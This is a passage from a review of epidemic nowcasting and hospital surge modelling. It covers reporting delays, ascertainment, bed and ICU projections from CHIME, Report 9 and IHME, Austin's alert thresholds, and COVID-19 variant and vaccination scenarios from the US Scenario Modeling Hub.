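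Most models' national estimates had a weighted interval score about 80% lower than the uncorrected figures. The best model, from the Technical University of Ilmenau, had a score about 90% lower. It was the only one to use case counts as well as hospital data, and it allowed for delays of up to 84 days, while most others allowed for only about 40. A simple average of all the models did best for the most recent week, which matters most to officials.

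Calibration was much worse. Only the Ilmenau model and, for recent days, one from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology came close to the stated coverage. The other models' intervals were too narrow. For some models, the intervals for dates 28 days earlier contained few of the final figures.

One reason was the 40-day limit, which left out later reports and made the nowcasts slightly too low. On the first day, the intervals were wide enough to cover this error. Two weeks later the intervals had narrowed, but the nowcasts still left out those reports.

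How teams calculated the intervals also mattered. Most derived them from their model's own equations, which do not allow for the model being wrong. Ilmenau and Karlsruhe based theirs on the errors of their past nowcasts. The Robert Koch Institute added up nowcasts for smaller groups as if their errors were independent. With 16 states and a typical error of 10 patients in each, the typical national error would be 40 if the errors were independent, but 160 if they all went in the same direction, as they might after a public holiday. The institute later assumed strongly correlated errors, which improved its score, but its intervals remained too narrow.

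Coverage improved when the researchers counted only reports that arrived within 40 days, so some of the low coverage was due to how the count was defined. The 40-day count may be a better target for hospital planning, since a patient admitted months after a positive test may well be there for another reason.

Nowcasts can fail when reporting delays change suddenly. In mid-November 2021, overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony fell behind with their reports, and most models produced nowcasts that were too low. Wolffram and colleagues knew of the problem and posted a warning on their website. The same problem occurred across Germany after Easter 2022. Saxony's case is more worrying for planners because the surge itself caused the error, so a nowcast that assumes normal delays is likely to underestimate demand when hospitals are fullest.

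### Simple methods and short records

Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, turned the Karlsruhe method, a chain-ladder calculation with intervals based on past errors, into a general tool. While checking it, they found a coding mistake in the original that affected the intervals. Their version improved the national score by 12%. On the German data by age group, its 95% intervals contained 96% of the outcomes, counting reports up to 40 days late. This was a retrospective test on cleaned data, but it suggests that good calibration does not require a complicated model.

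For norovirus in England, two more complex models did perform better than the simple method. A statistical model that smoothed counts and allowed for weekdays scored 35% better, and a Bayesian model scored 11% better. All three methods gave estimates that were too low on 14 January 2024, apparently because unusually few reports had arrived for the previous two days.

In a new epidemic, the larger difficulty is the lack of past data on reporting delays. By default, the tool uses a history three times as long as the longest delay, so it used 120 days of data for Germany. An analyst with a shorter record can borrow delays from another place or group, but the estimates may be less accurate. When Johnson and colleagues applied national delays to each German age group, the average score (lower is better) rose by 14%. For children under five, whose reports arrived faster than average, it more than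 doubled. They expect borrowing to work better where counts are sparse or delays change quickly.

When New Zealand's forecasters began a winter programme in 2025, they had past counts only in their final form, with no earlier versions to show how the figures had changed. Plank, Young and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* that late additions to COVID-19 case counts probably biased their forecasts downwards. Officials also added some hospital admissions late and reclassified others as unrelated to COVID-19, and real-time estimates of admissions were usually higher than the final ones. Dividing a count by the share reported so far cannot correct for patients who are later removed from it. Modellers can measure both kinds of revision if health agencies save every version of their data from the first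 day of an outbreak.

### How much nowcasting improves forecasts

Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026), in *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations*, tested this directly. They forecast weekly German admissions for severe acute respiratory infections (SARI) from November 2023 to September 2024. The first release of each week's data contained about 75% of the eventual total. They gave three forecasting models four different starting points:

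- the uncorrected counts
- the counts without the latest week
- 39 possible versions of recent weeks, taken from a nowcast
- the final counts, which no forecaster could have had at the time.

The nowcasts generally produced better forecasts than the uncorrected or shortened data, especially one or two weeks ahead. At three and four weeks, one model did slightly better without the latest week of data. Final counts would have improved the forecasts little compared with nowcasts. Two models did slightly worse with final counts at some horizons, possibly because the range of nowcasts had widened forecasts that were otherwise too narrow.

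These results come from a single season of familiar diseases with fairly stable reporting. Correcting recent counts also did not help the models predict a change in direction. In early 2024, the combined forecast implied that the peak had passed, but a second, higher peak followed.

An indirect estimate comes from a dispute over a Google artificial intelligence (AI) system that writes forecasting programs. Its developers reported that its forecasts of US COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25 scored 11% better than the CDC's ensemble. But the system had used revised data, while the CDC's forecasters had only the counts available at the time. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) grouped the forecasts by how much the most recent count was later revised.

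| Later revision of the latest count | Google's score as a share of the CDC ensemble's |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

The two systems scored equally where the data hardly changed, but the system with revised data scored 31% better where the latest count changed by more than a quarter. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of the total difference. Because the two forecasting systems are different, the comparison doesn't exactly isolate the effect of revisions, and no nowcast could recover all the accuracy lost to them. It suggests, though, that the loss is concentrated in a few badly reported weeks. A revised version of Google's system later competed in real time, in 2025–26, and ranked first for all three diseases it forecast.

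### Infections that nobody reports

A nowcast estimates reports that have not yet arrived. People who are never tested never appear in the reporting triangle, so even a perfect nowcast of cases can miss most infections. Estimates of R are sound if the share of infections reported is constant, but not if it changes. Suppose infections are level, but the share reported falls from 40% to 20% over four weeks. Reported cases halve, and if five days separate one infection from the next, R appears to be about 0.88 instead of 1. The CDC's 2014 correction for unreported Ebola cases used a constant factor of 2.5, so it could not have captured such a change. Estimates of hidden Ebola cases in 2026 face the same difficulty.

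Modellers need a measure of infection that does not depend on who seeks a test. Infection surveys provide one by testing a random sample of people, whether or not they feel ill. Britain's Office for National Statistics ran a large one from 2020 to 2023. If 100 of 10,000 people sampled in a city of a million test positive, then about 10,000 people in the whole city would test positive. If each person tests positive for 10 days, there are about 1,000 new infections a day. If laboratories report 200 cases a day, ascertainment (the share of infections reported) is about 20%.

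Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 800 to 1,200 infections a day. If people test positive for 15 days instead of 10, the central estimate drops to 667. People who refuse to take part may also differ from those who agree. A survey is of little use early in an outbreak, because with one person in 10,000 infected, the same sample would find one case on average, and often none.

Wastewater sampling covers everyone connected to a sewer, including people who never see a doctor. Infected people shed viral material, and laboratories measure its concentration in sewage. If the concentration rises while reported cases fall, reported cases may be capturing a smaller share of infections. Wastewater data are better for tracking trends than for estimating the total number of infections, because rain dilutes sewage and the amount each person sheds varies with the stage of illness and possibly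 the variant.

Hospital admissions depend less on testing policy than case counts do, especially if hospitals count patients by symptoms. Germany's SARI system does this, using diagnostic codes from about 70 hospitals that handle around 6% of the country's admissions. Such a system can't by itself distinguish COVID-19 from influenza. Admissions also lag infections, and the infection-hospitalisation ratio changes. When the milder Omicron variant replaced Delta in January 2022, the Ilmenau model's nowcasts became too high because it applied a constant hospitalisation rate to cases.

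New Zealand's case counts in 2025 left the total number of infections unclear. At the winter peak, the country of 5.3 million people recorded about 28 COVID-19 cases a day, mostly from tests in hospitals. Plank and colleagues could not estimate the share of infections that were reported from their data, so they set it to 100% and treated the modelled infections as only those that would eventually be reported. If the true share were 10%, about 0.5% of the population would be infected in a hundred days at the peak rate. If it were 1%, about 5% would be infected, enough to have some effect on immunity.

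Their forecasts of reported cases and admissions did not depend on that number, provided ascertainment stayed constant. Up to 28 days ahead, the 95% intervals contained 99.5% of daily case counts and 97.7% of daily admissions, so they were somewhat too wide. The estimated ratio of admissions to cases changed little, but this does not show that ascertainment was constant. A fall in testing should normally raise the ratio, but most tests took place in hospitals, so the two counts were not independent, and the ratio could have stayed steady while infections outside hospitals rose or fell.

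## COVID-19, 2020–2022: stress-testing hospitals with simulated surges

A hospital manager with a good estimate of current infections still has to work out how many beds and nurses those infections will require, and when. During COVID-19, hospitals and governments ran simulated epidemics through models of admissions and length of stay. Some used the results to find where capacity would run out, and others treated them as predictions.

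### From infections to beds

If I is the number of new infections on each day, daily admissions A and occupied beds B are

$$A_t = h\sum_{d} f_d\, I_{t-d}, \qquad B_t = \sum_{s\ge 0} g_s\, A_{t-s}$$

Here h is the infection-hospitalisation ratio, f is the probability that an admission comes d days after infection, and g is the share of patients still in hospital s days after admission. When daily infections are constant, occupied beds equal daily admissions multiplied by the average stay. For example, 10,000 infections a day and a ratio of 2% lead to 200 admissions a day, which fill 1,600 beds if the average stay is eight days.

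During a surge, hospital admissions lag behind infections. In *Report 9*, an Imperial College London study, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) assumed about five days from infection to symptoms and another five to admission. Suppose 2% of infected people are admitted for eight days each, and infections have been growing exponentially at a rate of 0.1 a day to reach 10,000 today. People admitted today were infected ten days ago, when there were about 3,700 infections a day, so there are 74 admissions today and a little over 400 occupied beds. If infections now stay at 10,000 a day, admissions will still climb to 200 a day over the next ten days, and occupied beds will reach 1,600 after 18 days, about four times today's number.

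Intensive care makes the average stay longer. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that 30% of hospital patients would need it and stay 16 days, 10 of them in an intensive care unit (ICU), while the others would stay eight days. The average stay would then be 10.4 days, and 200 admissions a day would fill 2,080 beds, 600 of them in ICUs.

Those 600 beds also need nurses. Suppose each nurse looks after two ICU patients and works three 12-hour shifts a week. Keeping 300 nurses on duty around the clock then takes 1,400 nurses, or about 1,560 if a tenth are off sick, which is likely when the virus is also infecting staff. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) reports that the main shortage in US surges was of trained staff rather than space or equipment.

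Planners can also start from the available beds. A University of Toronto tool described in *COVID-19 Models for Hospital Surge Capacity Planning* uses them to estimate the largest number of new cases a day that a health system could manage. With the assumptions above, 300 free ICU beds would be enough for at most 5,000 infections a day, however many ordinary beds the city had.

### How comorbidity changes demand

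A comorbidity is another illness, such as diabetes or heart disease, that a patient already has. Suppose 6% of infected people with some condition go to hospital, compared with 1% of other infected people. The average ratio of hospitalizations to infections then depends on what share of the infected have the condition. The table assumes 10,000 infections a day.

| | 20% of the infected have the condition | 30% have it |
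|---|---|---|
| Daily admissions with the condition | 120 | 180 |
| Daily admissions without it | 80 | 70 |
| Average infection-hospitalisation ratio | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Beds, if everyone stays eight days | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Beds, if stays are ten days with the condition and five without | 1,600 | 2,150 |

Hospital demand depends on the share of vulnerable people among those infected, which can change while the population stays the same. An outbreak that moves from universities to nursing homes will fill more beds even if total infections are level. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* describes an early two-stage plan for Austin, Texas, that was fairly robust when the researchers varied future transmission, but not when they relaxed the assumption that vulnerable people would be shielded from infection.

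Age complicates the calculation because older people have more comorbidities. Suppose 5% of infected people in one age group go to hospital, and half the group has a condition that triples the risk. The correct ratios are 2.5% without the condition and 7.5% with it. A modeller who uses 5% for people without the condition and triples it for the rest gets an average of 10%, because the 5% already included the higher-risk half. Austin's later model avoids this double counting by giving each of its five age groups separate low-risk and high-risk compartments (Arslan, Morton and colleagues, 2021, *Projections for Austin's COVID-19 Staged Alert System*).

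### Where the ratios came from

Few places had their own data in March 2020, so modellers used data from elsewhere. Ferguson and colleagues started from an analysis of Chinese cases, adjusted it for differences in infection rates by age, and scaled the hospitalisation rates to match those expected among British and American patients over 80. They estimated that 4.4% of infections in Britain would lead to hospital admission. Among people with symptoms, the share ranged from 0.1% of children under 10 to 27.3% of people aged 80 and over. They assumed that 30% of hospitalised patients would need intensive care, based on a clinician's summary of early reports from Britain, China and Italy.

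Two American hospital systems made quite different assumptions. *Locally Informed Simulation to Predict Hospital Capacity Needs During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Weissman, Crane-Droesch and colleagues, April 2020) presents the University of Pennsylvania's model. *Locally Informed Modeling to Predict Hospital and Intensive Care Unit Capacity* (Fort, Seoane and colleagues, 2020) reports that Ochsner Health, in New Orleans, adapted that model.

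| Source of assumptions | Infections leading to intensive care | Days in intensive care | ICU beds filled by 10,000 infections a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weissman and colleagues | 0.4% | 8 | 320 |
| Ferguson and colleagues | 1.3% | 10 | 1,320 |
| Fort and colleagues | about 3% | 11, or 14 on a ventilator | about 4,000 |

The twelvefold range in the hospitalization ratio affects forecasts of next week's bed demand less than forecasts of the peak. A hospital can estimate infections from its own patient count. Pennsylvania's hospitals had 13 COVID-19 patients on 23 March 2020 and about 15% of the regional market, so the region had roughly 87 patients. If 2.5% of infections lead to hospitalization, that suggests about 3,500 infections, compared with 157 known ones. Halving the ratio doubles the estimated infections but leaves projected admissions for the next few days unchanged. But at the peak,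 the size of the population limits the number of infections, so using a ratio twice the true value doubles the projected number of patients.

Ratios of hospitalizations to infections tend to be too high when they are based on hospital records, because hospitals test their patients thoroughly. Suppose 200 of 10,000 infected people are in hospital and all 200 get a test, but only a fifth of the others do. Laboratories then record 2,160 infections, and the apparent ratio is 9.3% instead of 2%.

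Uneven testing can also distort comparisons between groups. In the comorbidity example, suppose that 40% of people with the condition who stay out of hospital get tested, compared with 15% of those without it. The apparent ratios are then about 14% and 6%, so a condition that multiplies the risk of admission by six seems only to about double it. Another mistake is to assume that the condition is as common among infected people as it is among patients on the wards. In the 20% example, 60% of admitted patients have the condition. Using 60% as the share among all infected people gives a ratio of 4% and an estimate of twice as many beds as needed.

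Early estimates of length of stay are often too low because they leave out patients who are still in hospital. Treatment also changes. In Austin, the share of COVID-19 hospital patients in intensive care fell from 45% to 30% between March and August 2020. In New Orleans, doctors learned to treat more patients without ventilators, and ventilator use fell well below early projections.

### Pennsylvania's planning tool

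Weissman and colleagues built the first version of the COVID-19 Hospital Impact Model for Epidemics (CHIME) in two days, after hospital leaders asked for projections. It is an SIR model with a web page where managers can change the assumptions. Besides the local figures above, the inputs included the epidemic's doubling time, the share of hospital patients needing intensive care (16%), the share of those needing a ventilator (46%), and average stays of 12 days in hospital and 8 in intensive care. The program drew 1,000 combinations of input values from plausible ranges and ran the model with each one.

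The table shows the central estimates of peak demand at three hospitals in Philadelphia, counting only COVID-19 patients.

| | Doubling every 2 days | Every 6 days | Every 10 days | Existing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds | 12,650 | 4,467 | 3,131 | 1,045 |
| ICU beds | 1,608 | 487 | 338 | 253 |
| Ventilators | 599 | 170 | 118 | 183 |

Even with the slowest growth, demand for ordinary beds exceeded capacity in 99.6% of simulations, so the conclusion about beds was firm within the model. The conclusion about ventilators was less certain. With doubling every six days, the chance of running out was 50%, and a modest error in the share of patients needing ventilators could change the conclusion.

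Weissman and colleagues' best case, in which infections doubled every ten days, was far from the best possible outcome. With a 14-day recovery time, the three doubling times correspond to an R0 of about 5.9, 2.6 and 2.0. In an SIR model with constant transmission, only growing immunity stops the epidemic, so about 79% of the region would catch the virus even in the best case. None of the three scenarios included distancing strong enough to make infections fall. This was reasonable for a stress test, but it made the range of scenarios a poor guide to what was likely.

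The CHIME projections helped leaders agree to cancel elective surgery and decline some transfers. They also helped the health system obtain a state waiver to continue building a new hospital tower, which would make 119 beds available early. The paper appeared before the projected peak, so it could not compare the projections with actual demand or test the expectation that CHIME would "save many lives."

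Fort and colleagues compared simulated epidemic paths with hospital patient counts in New Orleans. Too few people there could get tests, so the team estimated the epidemic's size from the number of ICU patients. They then plotted several paths with different reproduction numbers, as hurricane forecasters plot possible storm tracks, and checked which one the patient counts followed. The ICU count first followed a path with a reproduction number of 2.0. After the city and state introduced distancing, it moved towards a path with 1.3, while the number of patients in ordinary beds moved towards one with 1.5.

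Demand peaked by 6 April 2020 at 250 ICU beds and 487 ordinary beds, and Ochsner had added 130 ICU beds by then. The simulated paths covered such a wide range that one was likely to fall close to the outcome, and the team learned which one only as patients arrived. Fort and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that the model "accurately predicted" the peak. The comparison better supports the claim that tracking admissions against several paths helped managers expand in time.

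### The bed calculation in *Report 9*

Ferguson and colleagues used an agent-based model to compare policies for Britain and the United States. They set R0 at 2.4 and estimated that, without control measures or changes in behaviour, 81% of people would catch the virus. Britain could supply about 5,000 ICU beds in a surge.

| Policy in Britain | Peak ICU beds needed |
|---|---|
| No measures | 180,000 |
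| Three months of home isolation and household quarantine, with distancing for people over 70 | about 60,000 |
| Isolation, quarantine and distancing for everyone | 11,000 |
| Isolation, distancing for everyone and school closure | 2,000 |
| All four measures | 1,800 |

In the last three rows, distancing and any school closures begin when 100 new COVID-19 patients a week enter intensive care, and stop when that number falls to 25. With all four measures, distancing is in force 77% of the time over two years.

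This is a full stress test because it identifies both the trajectories that overwhelm hospitals and the actions that prevent this outcome. The case against the three-month policy was strong because demand was at least eight times capacity even with a more optimistic assumption about intensive care. The estimated share of infections needing an ICU bed could therefore have been several times too high without changing the conclusion. Until a few days earlier, British planners had assumed half the ICU demand, but half of the 60,000 is still six times the number of available beds.

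The ranking of the stricter policies depended more on guesses about behaviour. The estimated benefit of closing schools depended on the assumption that children transmit the virus as much as adults do. The model also assumed that distancing would reduce contacts outside home, school and work by 75%. Ferguson and colleagues said they were very uncertain how people would respond, and thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour without being told to.

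Britain locked down a week after the report came out, so the 180,000 figure was never tested. The developers later released the code for the main tables (Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, in *CovidSim Report 9*), and the code received a certificate of reproducibility. The certificate is evidence that the code produces the published numbers, but not that its assumptions were right.

### IHME's curves

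The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, took a different approach. Instead of simulating infections, its first model fitted a curve to cumulative deaths per person:

$$D(t) = \frac{p}{2}\Big[1 + \operatorname{erf}\big(\alpha(t-\beta)\big)\Big]$$

Here p is the final death rate, β is the date when deaths peak and α sets how fast the curve rises. The error function, erf, makes the curve S-shaped, so daily deaths follow a symmetrical bell curve. IHME estimated bed demand from deaths by working back to each patient's admission date, then adding the number of surviving patients expected for each death.

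IHME based its model on deaths, which were better recorded than cases. Hospitals urgently needed projections, and IHME built the model after requests from the University of Washington's medical school, other hospital systems and state governments. In late March 2020 it projected about 81,000 US deaths over four months, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000. It also projected a national shortage of about 64,000 beds at the peak in mid-April, with a range of 8,000 to 251,000. These projections assumed that every state would introduce strict distancing within a week and keep it in place.

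Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, agreed that hospitals should prepare for a surge but objected to the forecasting method. The model used a bell curve, which falls as fast as it rises and cannot produce a second wave. Few places had yet seen an outbreak both rise and fall, and the fullest record came from Hubei, China, where controls were unusually strict. The model also assumed that distancing would have the same effect everywhere. Its projection of deaths in New York rose from 10,243 to 15,546 in three days. People also treated the top of the projected range as a worst case, but the model implied that under 5% of the population would catch the virus, and a larger epidemic would kill more people.

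Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, checked IHME's state forecasts of daily deaths. For the first four days they examined, the 95% intervals for the next day's deaths contained the actual number in only 24% to 49% of states. In April, coverage rose to between 74% and 100%, mainly because IHME had widened the intervals, but the central predictions were no more accurate. A major revision in early May narrowed the intervals, and next-day coverage fell to 45%.

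*How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021) defends IHME by arguing that critics misread its conditional projection as a forecast. This explains errors in predictions made months ahead well, since states did not keep distancing in place as the model assumed. It doesn't explain errors in predictions made one day ahead, because people who would die the next day had caught the virus weeks before. Some of those errors were probably noise in reporting. On 30 March, deaths fell below the prediction interval in 47% of states, and the next day they were above it in 51%. But an interval for reported deaths should allow for that noise.

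Marchant and colleagues tested forecasts of deaths, so their results don't directly measure the error in hospital demand. But IHME calculated beds from deaths, so errors in the death curve passed into the bed estimates. According to Johns Hopkins' *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*, a review of the first projections, later runs of the model projected lower demand.

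### Austin's alert stages

Austin's planners used simulated epidemics to decide when to change restrictions. The city introduced its alert system in May 2020, and the version that Yang and colleagues analyse had four stages of restrictions. The city changed stages when the seven-day average of new COVID-19 admissions crossed a threshold. Admissions were a better signal than case counts, which rose and fell with testing, and an earlier one than deaths or ICU occupancy.

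The researchers simulated the epidemic from October 2020 to September 2021, using local hospital data to estimate how much transmission fell at each stricter stage. They gave each day in a stage ten times the penalty of a day in the stage below. Among thresholds that kept ICU demand within capacity in at least 95% of 300 simulations, they searched for those with the lowest expected total penalty. The best thresholds were 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day.

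Hospitals had estimated that they could care for 1,500 COVID-19 patients, including 331 in intensive care. With 30% of patients in intensive care, ICU beds would run out first, at about 1,100 patients. The table compares five systems on 300 new simulations.

| What triggers the stages | Median days in the strictest stage | Chance that ICU demand exceeds capacity | Median peak of ICU patients |
|---|---|---|---|
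| Admissions, four stages | 14 | 2.7% | 255 |
| Admissions, two stages | 65 | 1.7% | 268 |
| Admissions, set to protect total beds instead of ICU beds | 0 | 20% | 275 |
| Share of ICU beds in use, as in France | 39 | 38% | 312 |
| New cases, as Harvard researchers proposed | 42 | 0% | 122 |

The French-style trigger led to more days of strict measures than the four-stage system and a much higher chance of running out of ICU beds. By the time patients fill intensive care, many more people are already infected, so the strictest measures start late and have to last longer.

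Harvard's thresholds led to four more weeks of the strictest measures than Austin's but halved the peak number of ICU patients. Yang and colleagues ranked Harvard's lower because their method counted days of restrictions against a set of thresholds but did not count illness or death as long as there were enough ICU beds. Someone who gave more weight to preventing illness could reasonably choose Harvard's.

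The first serious error was in the capacity estimate. In October 2020, hospitals reduced their estimate of ICU beds for COVID-19 patients from 331 to 200, because they had too few staff and more patients with other illnesses. The researchers recalculated and lowered the thresholds for the two strictest stages. Under the old thresholds, the median simulated peak would have been 255 patients, well above the new limit of 200.

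Austin entered the strictest stage on 23 December, and ICU patients peaked at just under 200 on 12 January 2021. Yang and colleagues, who designed the system, conclude that the change of stage prevented an overwhelming surge, "but just barely". The timing fits this conclusion, but people may also have become more careful as hospitals filled. By March, Austin's county had recorded 73 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 across Texas. That comparison is also weak evidence for the alert system, because counties differ in age, wealth and behaviour.

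Austin continued to test its thresholds as conditions changed. In November 2021, Arslan and colleagues simulated the Delta variant and two invented variants that spread even more easily, without claiming that the invented ones would appear. In the simulations, the existing rule for returning to the lowest stage led to surges that could threaten ICU capacity. Adding limits on reported cases greatly reduced that risk.

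### When preparation costs too much

A stress test needs a scenario with plausible severity and timing, but it doesn't have to be the most likely scenario. This is a good defence of CHIME's scenarios and *Report 9* against the complaint that the projected surge never came.

Preparing for a surge can itself cause harm, so a severe scenario alone cannot justify every precaution. The same was true of Britain's worst-case planning for influenza in 2009. Suppose that freeing 200 beds for a month means postponing operations, which seriously harms 10 patients. If a surge would seriously harm 100 patients without those beds, freeing them is worthwhile when the chance of a surge is above 10%. If a surge would harm only 20, the chance has to be above 50%. A stress test can estimate the harm from a surge, but the decision also depends on how likely a surge is, which makes it partly a forecasting problem.

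Underpreparing also leads to cancelled care. Yang and colleagues cite disruption to cancer services in Britain and bowel surgery in Italy when COVID-19 patients filled hospitals. The relevant comparison is between a limited, planned reduction in other care and a possibly larger, disorderly one. None of the models above measured the harm from postponing treatment, so they cannot show whether hospitals cancelled too much.

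Hospitals can limit the cost by preparing in steps. Training staff and planning how to convert operating rooms are fairly cheap, and managers can tie the costlier steps to admissions, as Austin did with its restrictions. Permanent construction is harder to match to a surge. Ochsner also decided to build 102 ICU beds by the end of June 2020, nearly three months after its first peak.

Hospitals can't wait for certainty, though, because adding beds takes time. Ochsner took about three weeks to add 84 ICU beds at its main hospital. If patient numbers double every six days, they grow elevenfold in that time. A hospital that will need 250 ICU beds would therefore have to start expanding when it has about 22 ICU patients, well before anyone can reliably predict the peak.

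Planners now use exercises and seasonal outlooks as well as bed models. In autumn 2025, Britain rehearsed its response to a fictional pandemic in a national exercise called Pegasus. Exercises like this can show whether officials would act on a warning in time, which is only an assumption in a bed model. The CDC publishes an outlook for each respiratory season. For 2025–26, it expected combined hospital admissions from COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) to peak at a similar level to the previous season.

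A hospital can start with such an outlook and then test scenarios in which epidemics peak at worse times. If COVID-19 and influenza patients each fill 300 beds at their peaks, the hospital may need little more than 300 beds when the peaks are far apart, but it will need 600 if they coincide.

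## COVID-19, 2020–2024: scenarios for new variants and vaccination

From late 2020, hospital surge projections could go out of date within months, because new variants replaced older ones and vaccines changed who caught the virus and who became seriously ill. Nobody could forecast these changes far ahead, so modellers projected the epidemic under several sets of assumptions about them.

### How a variant enters a model

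A mutation can change four quantities in a model. Greater transmissibility raises R0. Immune escape, the ability to infect people who are immune to earlier variants, lowers protection across the population. A change in severity alters the infection-hospitalisation ratio. A change in generation time, the interval between one infection and the next, alters how fast an epidemic grows at a given reproduction number.

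If p is the average protection against infection in the population, then

$$R_e = R_0(1-p)$$

With an R0 of 3 and 70% protection, Re is 0.9 and infections decline. A variant that halves protection to 35% raises Re to 1.95. A booster campaign that then raises protection to 45% lowers Re to 1.65.

The campaign leaves Re above 1, so infections still grow, but fewer people catch the virus overall. The table shows the results of applying the final-size equation to these figures. The calculation treats 70% protection as 70% of people being fully immune and assumes that boosters arrive before the wave.

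| | R0 | Protection | Re | People infected in the wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the variant | 3 | 70% | 0.9 | no wave |
| Immune escape | 3 | 35% | 1.95 | 51% |
| Immune escape, after boosters | 3 | 45% | 1.65 | 37% |
| Higher transmissibility, no immune escape | 6.5 | 70% | 1.95 | 23% |

As with hidden immunity in 2009, forecasters cannot tell from early case counts whether a new variant escapes immunity or only spreads more easily. In this example, though, immune escape leads to more than twice as many infections as easier spread does.

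As with Ebola, a longer generation time means a higher Re for the same observed growth. SPI-M-O (2021), the modelling group advising Britain's SAGE committee, estimated that the Omicron variant was growing at about 0.4 a day in England in mid-December 2021. In the SIR model, a seven-day infectious period would imply an Re of 3.8 at that growth rate, and controls would have to cut transmission by 74% to stop the growth. If the infectious period were a third shorter, Re would be 2.9 and a 65% cut would be enough.

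### Coverage, effectiveness and waning

A vaccine's effect on Re depends on coverage (the share of people who receive it) and effectiveness (how much it reduces each person's risk). Suppose 40% of people get a booster that raises their protection against infection from 35% to 60%. Average protection then rises by 10 points (40% of 25), from 35% to 45%, as in the example above.

Effectiveness against severe disease is usually higher, and small changes in it have large effects on hospital demand. University of Warwick modellers assumed that a booster gave 96% protection against severe disease from Delta and 85% against severe disease from Omicron, according to SPI-M-O's statement of 19 December 2021. The remaining risk rises from 4% to 15%, so boosted people would need almost four times as many hospital beds for the same exposure to the virus.

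The same modellers put a booster's protection against infection with Omicron at 60%. A boosted person who becomes infected therefore has 0.15/0.40, or about 38%, of an infected unvaccinated person's risk of severe disease. A simulation should apply this 38% to boosted people who are infected, because using 15% would count the protection against infection twice.

CDC's *Scenario Modeling Methods*, updated in September 2026, describes how the agency's current model represents waning protection. Protection against reinfection with the same variant starts at 100% and wanes to 40%, passing the halfway point of 70% after about 188 days. For a new variant with 20% immune escape, the model multiplies the starting and final levels by 0.8, giving 80% and 32%. Among people who become infected, a recent vaccine dose or earlier infection lowers the risk of needing hospital care by about 75%, but this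 benefit wanes to zero after roughly 700 days. Vaccine effectiveness against hospitalisation is therefore an output of the model and depends on when people were last infected or vaccinated.

Assumptions about waning protection can change projections considerably. When Barnard, Davies and colleagues (2021) shortened booster protection from six months to four in *Omicron scenarios*, projected hospital admissions rose by 15% and deaths by 19%. *Modelling the medium-term dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 transmission in England* later found that the extent of any resurgence in late 2022 depended largely on the assumed waning.

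### The US Scenario Modeling Hub

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, founded in December 2020, asks independent teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead under the same scenarios. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assesses the Hub's first 16 rounds, which produced nearly 1.8 million national and state projections.

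In most rounds, the organisers and public health officials chose two uncertainties or policies and set two levels for each, giving four scenarios. Round 12, in January 2022, paired each of two levels of immune escape for Omicron with each of two levels of severity. *Epihiper*, a paper on one of the models, gives the severity levels as 30% and 70% of Delta's. Comparing the four scenarios can show whether severity matters at both levels of immune escape.

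Weekly national admissions peaked at 146,000 in the scenario with low immune escape and low severity, and at 193,000 in the scenario with high immune escape and high severity. Immune escape made little difference, according to the notes accompanying the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub's *A Note on Scenario Modeling Hub Round 14* (2022).

Between four and nine teams took part in each round. Most used compartmental models and two used agent-based ones. The teams had to follow the scenarios but chose many other assumptions themselves. Each team submitted 23 percentiles for each week.

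From the fourth round, the Hub combined the teams' projections with a trimmed linear opinion pool, which averages probabilities after dropping the highest and lowest. Suppose six teams estimate the chance that weekly admissions will stay below 50,000, and their estimates are 5%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 95%. The ensemble's estimate is the average of the middle four, 55%. Repeating this for other thresholds gives a full probability distribution. If teams disagree about the peak, the ensemble's range stays wide.

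Two of the four scenarios in Round 13, in spring 2022, assumed that a hypothetical variant with moderate immune escape would begin circulating in the United States on 1 May. The scenarios also varied how long immunity against infection lasted, with a median of either 4 or 10 months. The ensemble projected 95,800 deaths over a year (95% range 9,000–324,000) with slow waning and no new variant, and 211,000 (52,000–466,000) with fast waning and the new variant. The two ranges overlapped for most of their length. A hospital could use such scenarios to decide what to prepare for, but they gave little indication of what the next winter would be like.

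### Separating wrong scenarios from wrong models

Howerton and colleagues first checked how often pairs of scenario assumptions bracketed reality, meaning that the true value fell between the two assumed values. For example, assumptions of 70% and 80% vaccine coverage bracket an actual coverage of 75%. The 14 published rounds contained 28 pairs. Data existed to check 19 of them, and 14 of those bracketed the true value.

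New variants caused more trouble, because a change in the dominant variant led to a major departure from the assumptions in half of the published rounds. Unexpected variants became dominant an average of 22 weeks into the projection period, and the median was only 16 weeks. The organisers needed an average of five weeks to publish results after finalising the scenarios. They cancelled Round 10 because Omicron appeared before they could release it.

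To test the models separately from the scenario assumptions, Howerton and colleagues looked for weeks in which the scenarios were close to reality. They excluded every week after an unexpected variant passed 50% of national cases, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, they chose the scenario closest to the observed vaccine coverage and the later estimates of the variant's properties. Where they could not tell which of two scenarios was closer, they weighted both equally. Errors in these "plausible scenario-weeks" should come mostly from the models.

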